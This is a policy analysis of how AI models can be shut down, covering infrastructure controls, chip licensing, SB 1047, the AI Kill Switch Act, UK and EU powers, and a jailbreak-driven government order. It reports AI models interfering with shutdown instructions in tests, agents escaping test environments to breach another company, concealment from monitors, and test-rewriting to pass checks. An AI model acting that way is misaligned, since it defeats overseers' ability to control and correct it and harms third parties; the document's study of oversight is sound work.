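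Withdrawing a model's tools works because the model only produces output. As Perez explains, a model's request to send an email does nothing until a program with access to an email account carries it out. That program is ordinary software, so someone can stop it by cancelling a password or closing an account. The wholesaler's bank could do this without knowing which model was behind the payments. In July, Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's models even though the company didn't know where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

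The wholesaler should first close the agent's access to the bank, because payment instructions the model has already issued may still go through if the developer stops inference before that. Cutting power is the crudest option because it can corrupt the logs investigators need and stops unrelated work in the same building.

Shutting down a model doesn't bring back money already sent, so Perez suggests that the law require a delay before some actions become final, for example by holding a transfer or keeping deleted files recoverable. A one-day hold on payments to new suppliers would probably cost the wholesaler little and give its staff time to cancel the payments to fake suppliers.

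### Keeping the control outside the model

In tests, AI models have sometimes interfered with instructions to shut down. The tests used artificial situations, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. They are still a good reason not to make a shutdown depend on the model's cooperation. The shutdown controls should be in the access system, the servers and the network, where the model has no permission to change them. The preamble to the EU's AI Act similarly calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

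A model that obeys every shutdown message would be unsafe too. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The shutdown system therefore has to verify who sent a command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

Controls outside the model are also harder for users to remove than safeguards the developer built into it. People who have the weights can strip out those safeguards with further training, but a cloud company can still close their accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that fifteen already rely on technology that a major provider runs commercially. However, it found none adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. These methods therefore depend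 largely on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### Copies that restart or belong to someone else

Engineers design large online services to survive fires, power cuts and broken machines. If five regions share a model's work equally and one goes down, the other four each take on 25% more. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publisher, points out that a service may route traffic around a disabled site in the same way, or restart the model elsewhere.

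The system that restarts copies of the model usually works from a target, such as "keep 400 copies running". When engineers stop a copy, the system treats the loss as a fault and starts a replacement. To shut the model down, they have to first set the target to zero in every region, then check that no copy is still answering requests. A company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may discover during an emergency that a forgotten backup system has its own target.

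Cloud partners also make a large model harder to shut down. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, so a developer may need a partner's staff to stop some copies. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the law. Perez notes that the Act does not specify these companies' duties to each other when the system has to stop. Their contracts could do so by naming a contact who is available at night and setting a time limit.

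Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had no such duties when they worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. A participant quoted by Perez said the group could not force any member to act, because that member would leave. Voluntary cooperation can work well when every company wants a worm gone, but it is less reliable when a shutdown would cost one of them most of its revenue.

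A model is hardest to shut down once its weights are published, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. Size limits the problem for many models, because one that needs a rack of specialised processors can run in fewer places than one that fits on a laptop. But developers keep finding ways to compress models, so this limit weakens over time.

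In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI confined to data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts they suggest researching include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Those measures would also disrupt hospitals and water plants, so it makes more sense to protect model weights from theft and to decide carefully whether to publish them.

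### California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first major bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a whole model. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. Before training began, the developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe when it would do so.

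The first drafts did not define the term. LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, shows a later draft adding "as defined" after it. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a full shutdown means halting three things:

- the training of a covered model
- any covered model that a developer controls
- all "derivatives" of it that a developer controls, including exact copies and versions that somebody has adjusted with a limited amount of further training

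The words about control mattered most to people who publish or use open models. The June 2024 version applied them to derivatives but not to the model itself, so a developer might have feared having to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that August that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could shut down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a June hearing, had already rejected that reading, saying that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. By the time the bill passed in late August, the words about control applied to the model as well.

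That amendment settled most of the dispute, but it also meant that a developer's shutdown duty would not cover copies it had given away. For those copies, the main safeguard was the developer's decision whether to publish the model, because the bill barred developers from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Developers also had to protect the weights from theft.

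The bill did not define "controlled", so it was unclear whether copies on a cloud partner's servers counted. A separate duty partly covered those copies by requiring operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models (the June version had mentioned only training). But this duty applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a downloaded copy takes far less.

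In the final bill, legislators also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The June version had expressly let a court order a full shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill mentioned only injunctions in general, though a judge could perhaps have used one to order a full shutdown.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

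Newsom did not object to the shutdown duty specifically, and his objections are weaker against it than against the rest of the bill. Although size is a poor measure of danger, it is a reasonable guide to how hard a shutdown will be. A company that serves millions of people from several data centres can't improvise a shutdown as easily as a small firm with a few servers.

### Switches inside the chips

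Some researchers want to build a shutdown control into the processors that run large models. In a 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a security module that would let a chip work only while it held a valid licence. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would issue a digitally signed licence, valid for, say, 30 days. The chip would check the signature and the date, and stop working if no new licence arrived.

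Unlike a system with an ordinary off switch, a system with a renewable licence stops by default unless somebody renews the licence. This could shut down smuggled chips and downloaded models that no developer controls, without anyone having to find the building they are in. Current export controls can't do this because they govern who buys a chip, not what happens to it afterwards.

With a 30-day licence, a chip could run for up to a month after the issuer decided to stop it, which is too slow for an emergency. A one-day licence would let the issuer stop chips sooner, but any failure at the issuer lasting more than a day would shut down every chip that depended on it. The licence also applies to the whole chip, so refusing to renew it would stop any medical research running there as well as a dangerous model.

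Building kill switches into chips raises a serious security objection. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that they would create a single point of failure for hackers to exploit. Safety systems can become targets. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware called Triton, which attackers had built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez notes that it was discovered only because it accidentally stopped the plant. An attacker could keep banned chips running by stealing a licence issuer's signing key, or disable data centres across the world by blocking licence renewals.

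Whoever issues the licences could also abuse them, for example by refusing to renew those of a political opponent or a rival country. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Foreign buyers who expect a remote switch may buy their chips elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues support such controls but acknowledge that they would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

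Letting any one of several independent bodies renew a chip's licence could limit abuse, because the chip would stop only if all of them refused. But in an emergency, a single careless or captured body could keep a dangerous system running. Requiring every body to sign each renewal would make abuse easier, since any one of them could shut the chip down by refusing.

These choices are still mostly theoretical. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave chip-level controls their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototypes existed. They saw no technical obstacle to controls for a whole data centre. Even if manufacturers add licence modules to new chips, the millions already sold will not have them.

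### A hospital that loses its model

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department sees 20 patients an hour. A frontier model summarises each patient's notes, and a nurse reads the summary in two minutes and decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor. Without the summary, reading the notes takes six minutes. One nurse can do an hour's work in 40 minutes with the model. Without it, the same work takes 120 minutes, so the department needs two nurses.

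At 10:00 the developer learns that the newest version sometimes leaves allergies out of its summaries. If the developer stops inference at once, the nurse can assess only 10 patients an hour, and the queue grows by 10 every hour. By the time a second nurse arrives at 13:00, 30 people are waiting. Two nurses can keep up with new arrivals but can't shorten the queue, so the hospital needs a third nurse for three hours to clear it.

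In a staged shutdown, the developer warns the hospital at 10:00 and moves it to the previous version at 10:30. That version doesn't have the fault, but its summaries are less clear and take three minutes each to read. The work now fills all 60 minutes of each hour, so one nurse can just keep up, without a break, until a second arrives. The developer can then stop the faulty version without causing a queue.

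| | Abrupt shutdown at 10:00 | Staged shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed with faulty summaries after 10:00 | 0 | About 10 |
| Patients waiting at 13:00 | 30 | None |
| Extra nurses needed | 2 | 1 |

The choice depends on how common the fault is. If one summary in 200 omits an allergy, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one of those 10 patients is affected, and a nurse who knows about the fault can ask each patient directly. If half the summaries are wrong, or an attacker has taken control of the model, the developer should stop it immediately, even though a queue will form.

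A staged shutdown also takes preparation. The developer has to keep the earlier version on enough servers to take over, which is expensive if nobody normally uses that version. The hospital has to test its software with it in advance. The kill-switch bill before the U.S. House of Representatives includes falling back to an earlier version as an option. However, the earlier version may share the fault, or an order may cover both versions. The hospital's safe state therefore has to let nurses assess patients without any model.

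A hospital that relies on a large AI model may have to work without it for some time after a shutdown. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its public model in June 2026, according to an Axios report cited by Perez, and did not fully restore it until 1 July, 19 days after the order. A hospital could call in an extra nurse at 90 minutes' notice, but it would need a new staff rota to cover 19 days.

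Perez proposes that the law require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as assessing arriving patients in a hospital. U.S. rules already require hospitals to plan for keeping health data secure in an emergency, but they don't require hospitals to be able to deliver care without AI. For this department, the minimum might be a second nurse on call at all hours, whom the hospital would have to pay even in years when the model never stopped.

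## Laws and bills that let a government order a shutdown

A company that can shut down its model may still refuse because it would lose revenue and cut off its customers, or because it disagrees with officials about the danger. By December 2026, only the European Union had the legal power to withdraw a general-purpose model from its market. The United States had a bill, Britain had a proposed amendment, and California had a recommendation to its legislators.

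### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The American bill is the most detailed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the House text, an AI system counts as "covered technology" if its development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would value that computing power at the prices U.S. cloud companies charge, so a developer could not get below the threshold by owning its chips or buying them cheaply.

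The duties fall on a "covered entity", an organisation that runs such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means. An organisation is covered only if it and its affiliates together had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The bill would not cover a laboratory with a very capable model and no paying customers, or a company in its first year of sales. It probably would not cover a company that only publishes model weights for download either, since a download is not a hosted service. But it could cover a software firm that earns $500 million from a product built on somebody else's model, even if the firm controls only its own access to that model.

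Within 90 days of the bill's passage, and every year after, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions, taking account of the burden on small businesses, national security and how developers release their weights. These updates would help the law keep up with the technology, but they would also let one official extend the law to new companies without a vote in Congress. Purely academic, personal or non-commercial use would stay exempt.

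### What a covered company would have to build

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the accounts to suspend, and the grounds include a risk that a user will break the law or the company's terms of service, which is a much lower bar than catastrophe. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a serious incident, but the company would have to build the tool in advance.

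The bill doesn't mention halting a training run, which California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to do. A model still in training might not count as covered technology until its developer has spent the $100 million.

The bill would require the Secretary only to consider requiring a graduated response framework, with gentler measures than an off switch. These could include slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling a single capability, suspending it, or moving the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such a step could disrupt critical infrastructure, but could then require only an off switch and still comply. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) makes the framework sound more certain than it is, saying the act would "authorize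 and establish a graduated response framework".

The bill's binding rules are due within 90 days, but the voluntary standards on how to shut a model down are due within 180 days. Companies could therefore have to build the control three months before the government publishes its advice on building it. The bill also does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown.

### Which incidents would allow an order

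The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with one
- conduct by the technology that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
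- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second item requires any harm. This is the bill's main strength, because when a model hides its actions from its monitors, officials could treat that as a warning and act before anyone is hurt.

It also makes the fourth item extremely broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights. But it introduces them with "including", so they don't limit the definition. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that faulty software seems to pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. If a model handled a billion requests a day and this happened once in a million, the company would have 1,000 covered incidents a day and 15 days to report each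 one. The Secretary could not fix this in the yearly update, which can change the definitions of covered companies and technology but not the definition of an incident.

A requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident would protect companies from the worst consequences, since a national shutdown over one rewritten test would plainly not meet it. The reporting duty has no proportionality limit. A severity threshold for the fourth item would keep the government from receiving so many trivial reports that it could miss a serious one.

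The list does not include dangerous capabilities. If testers found that a public model could help almost anyone attack a power grid, the Secretary could not order it shut down until an incident had occurred. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind the Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models, which was that they were too good at hacking. But the bill as written would not allow an order based on hacking skill alone.

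### From the order to the courts

The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal civilian cyber-defence agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. As soon as practicable after receiving the order, the company would have to preserve the model weights and telemetry (the data the system recorded about its own operation), tell operators and users as far as practicable about the order and how it might affect them, and then confirm to the Secretary that it had complied.

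Officials would have to verify the shutdown through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Preserving the weights helps officials find out what went wrong and lets the company resume service if the order turns out to be a mistake. But someone could still steal the stored copy, so a shutdown under this bill would have to include guarding it.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused. The company could therefore wait up to a week after the order to learn that it had lost, possibly without receiving a reason. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

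Keeping the model off during an appeal makes sense, since a dangerous model could do a lot of damage in a week. But the shutdown could also hurt people who have no say in it. A hospital that relied on the model would receive a notice, but only the company could petition the Secretary or go to court under the bill. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. If an order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence, the government could still act quickly, and a shutdown would be less likely to drag on.

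After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company earning $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. The biggest developers could afford to pay it and keep operating. But the Attorney General could also sue, and a company that ignored a court order would face much more serious consequences.

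One provision could undo part of this by excusing any "technical defect" that leads to a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a faulty report form, but if the off switch failed during an emergency, the company could call the failure a technical defect and claim 30 days to repair it.

### Would the bill have covered the July incident?

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came out days after OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" incident involving two of its most advanced models. The models had escaped a test environment and broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to that incident. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so its drafters had probably finished it before OpenAI's disclosure,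 which may explain why the bill fits the incident badly.

The main difficulty is the exclusion for testing. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The models broke out during internal evaluations, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a statement from an advocacy group that supports the bill. So OpenAI could argue that everything that followed was part of a test.

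The government would have a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and a model that has left its environment is no longer controlled by it. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any test. The purpose of the exclusion also supports the government. It lets companies provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report every success, and a break-in at another company is not safe. But the bill never defines "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the term covers what happened. I expect a court would side with the government, but it would be better to settle the point before an emergency.

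The other difficulty is that the bill defines a covered company by the technology it offers to third parties. If OpenAI already sold both models, it met that requirement. For an unreleased model, the definitions can be read in two ways. OpenAI might count as a covered company because of its public products, and its duties would then extend to every large model it runs, including those in its laboratory. Or the definitions might apply to each model separately, and an unreleased one would not be covered.

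If the bill did apply, the escape would probably count as a loss of control, since the bill lists a model altering safety restrictions without authorisation as an example. But an order could not have stopped the break-in. Hugging Face's own defences did that, and the Secretary would not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. An order could still have been useful afterwards, by pausing further tests, preserving the evidence and letting officials check that both had been done.

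The gap matters beyond this one case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Congress could close the gap by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the controlled environment and stating that unreleased models are covered.

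### The Senate bill that Rand Paul blocked

A different proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, is the AI "kill switch" bill that headlines in September said the Senate had blocked. On 16 September, Kennedy asked to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

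Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but it would let the companies decide when to use it and give the government no power to order a shutdown. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters backed a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result is better evidence for a bill like Kennedy's than for the federal power in the House bill.

Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds largely address that concern, because few medical tools earn $500 million a year. Paul also proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

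Three Senate AI bills had no vote scheduled, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. They were Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Later that month, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

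Senators were also negotiating a broader draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those bipartisan efforts had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold thought it unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

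### California's recommendation

California has moved towards its own shutdown power. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and explore how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. The order also directed state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

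California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which came out on 18 November. Four experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The agency also consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the proposals, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

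The word "verified" improves on the House bill, under which officials check a shutdown only after ordering it. If an independent tester checks the protocol first, the company can repair a broken switch before anyone needs it.

The proposals would also apply independent testing to training and development as well as deployment, and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a law could cover an incident like July's whether or not the model was on sale. The governor's office cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments, so its advisers were aware of the problem.

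Open questions include what counts as an emergency, which official would decide, and how a company could appeal. The legislature would have to answer them by statute, because a governor's order cannot give the state the power to make private companies shut down their AI systems. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He leaves office in January 2027, and the governor-elect has pledged to act on the report.

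If Congress passed a law like the Senate draft, it might cancel California's shutdown power before anyone used it, however well the state law is written. That would be a fair exchange if the federal law included a working shutdown power of its own, but not if it included only a general duty of care.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

The British proposal focuses on data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with the campaign group ControlAI as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 other MPs from several parties sponsored it. ControlAI also supports the American bill.

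UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

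This trigger is harder to meet than the House bill's loss-of-control scenario, because a model merely hiding something from its monitors would not be enough. It also covers human misuse, so the Secretary could act if criminals used a model to attack hospitals, even if the model did exactly what they wanted.

The amendment is strongest on preparation. Regulations would have to require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not resume until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The Secretary of State would have seven days to explain the decision to Parliament and would have to try to arrange a debate in both houses. The American bill also requires companies to build a way to shut down and to report incidents. However, it does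 not require a secure line, exercises or corrective steps before a restart, and it sets no deadline for the report to Congress.

The penalty is less well drafted. The amendment makes it an offence to break the rules on preparation, but not expressly to disobey the shutdown direction itself, although later regulations might fill the gap. If the Secretary reasonably believed that an operator had committed the offence or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. A right to compensation protects businesses from a minister's mistakes, but the prospect of a large payout might also make a minister hesitate.

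Stopping only the AI system is the better option wherever the operator can separate it from the data centre's other work. The power would cover only data centres in Britain, which is a serious limit for a country that gets most of its advanced AI from abroad. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that an emergency power "only solves half the problem" because foreign suppliers already hold an effective kill switch over British services. His point is sound, although Civo would gain from a policy of buying British.

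The proposed UK kill switch amendment uses the term "superintelligence" only in a list of subjects for the government's six-monthly reports, and no shutdown power depends on the term. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates the proposal's effect when it says this could be the first law to define superintelligence.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons debated the amendment alongside many others on 16 June 2026. The bill went on to the House of Lords without the amendment. In September, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers there and called them a "vital safety net".

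The UK government preferred a milder amendment, which it tabled on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith objects that such a large step had so little time for debate, and fears that it will delay British access to foreign models.

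Inspection could find a dangerous fault before it causes an emergency, which a shutdown power can't do. But somebody would still need the authority to stop the model. Another part of the bill lets ministers give directions in the interests of national security, and they might be able to use it to order some shutdowns. Without Sobel's rules on equipment and exercises, though, a data centre might not know how to carry out such a direction safely.

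### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could not use this power during the July incident, a few weeks earlier. A provider that refuses a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, the same amount that the American bill's maximum fine would reach after 75 days of non-compliance.

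The procedure suits a careful investigation better than an emergency. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 93 sets no deadline for these steps and provides no separate, faster procedure.

The grounds for withdrawing a model are broad. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. But it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the measure is "necessary and appropriate". In principle it could withdraw a model because the provider refused to document it properly, although EU law also requires measures to be proportionate. The provider can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts. The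 challenge does not suspend the decision, but the provider can ask the judges to suspend it.

A withdrawal keeps a model off the EU market but lets it keep running elsewhere. A recall is meant to take a product out of use. This works for a hosted model, because the provider can cut off its European customers, but not for published weights that people have already downloaded.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If an unreleased model escaped from a laboratory today, its provider could make much the same argument as under the House bill.

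### The four powers compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report | UK amendment | EU Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it | Recommendation; needs a state law | Proposal; the government tabled inspection and testing powers instead | In force |
| Trigger | One of four listed incidents, outside testing | An emergency, not yet defined | An AI-related compromise of an important network that poses a catastrophic risk | "Necessary and appropriate" |
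| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The state | Secretary of State | European Commission |
| Target | A company with large AI revenue, and its model | AI companies and their models | A data centre, or an AI system in it | The provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, with no pause; to a federal court within 60 days | For legislators to decide | High Court, if officials step in; it may order compensation | EU courts |
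| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order; up to $2 million a day otherwise | For legislators to decide | An offence for breaking the rules on preparation; no amount set | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A government's power to order a shutdown depends heavily on where the model runs. In one hypothetical case, a San Francisco company runs a model in a Virginia data centre, and a British water company uses it to adjust its pumps. One night the model starts changing the pressure against the operators' instructions, and mains begin to burst.

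If all four powers were law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have the clearest case for ordering a shutdown, because the American bill lists disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure as one of its examples and does not limit incidents to the United States. The order could stop the model for every customer worldwide. California might be able to order the same thing, since the company is based there. The British minister could not shut down a building in Virginia, even though the burst mains are in Britain. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU as a precaution, but that would not help the pumps.

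The British minister would have to call officials in Washington and persuade them to consult two other departments about a foreign water supply. Meanwhile, the water company could cut the model's access to the pumps and run them by hand, if it still had staff who knew how.

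## Who should hold the power to shut a model down

The United States has no law written for shutting down AI models, but in June 2026 its government used an export law to take two models offline. Officials acted within about a day, on disputed facts, against a company they were already fighting in court.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners for finding and fixing security holes. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked most requests that could help a hacker. According to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on Thursday that Amazon researchers had got past those blocks. Getting past a model's safeguards with carefully worded requests is known as jailbreaking.

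In a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that "until further notice" it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it cut off access for everyone.

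David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said on X that weekend that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and had reluctantly turned to export controls after Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding.

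On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models.

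Anthropic's later tests suggest that attackers lost little from the shutdown. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers obtained one working demonstration of an attack, and that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong, and the government published no evidence with its order.

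Some of those affected were abroad. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks. Several European politicians called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers that no foreign government can switch off. A kill switch of their own would not protect these countries from a foreign shutdown. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for such a switch in September.

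### A power without a standard

Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had a plausible legal basis for it but no standard for using such a power. Export law covers technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

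That explains how officials could act so fast. But the procedure has no rules for how dangerous a model must be, how good the evidence must be, or what a company must do to get an order lifted. Rozenshtein wants Congress to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

Lawyers writing after the letter became public were more doubtful about the legal basis. A person who chats with a model never receives its weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in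 January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country.

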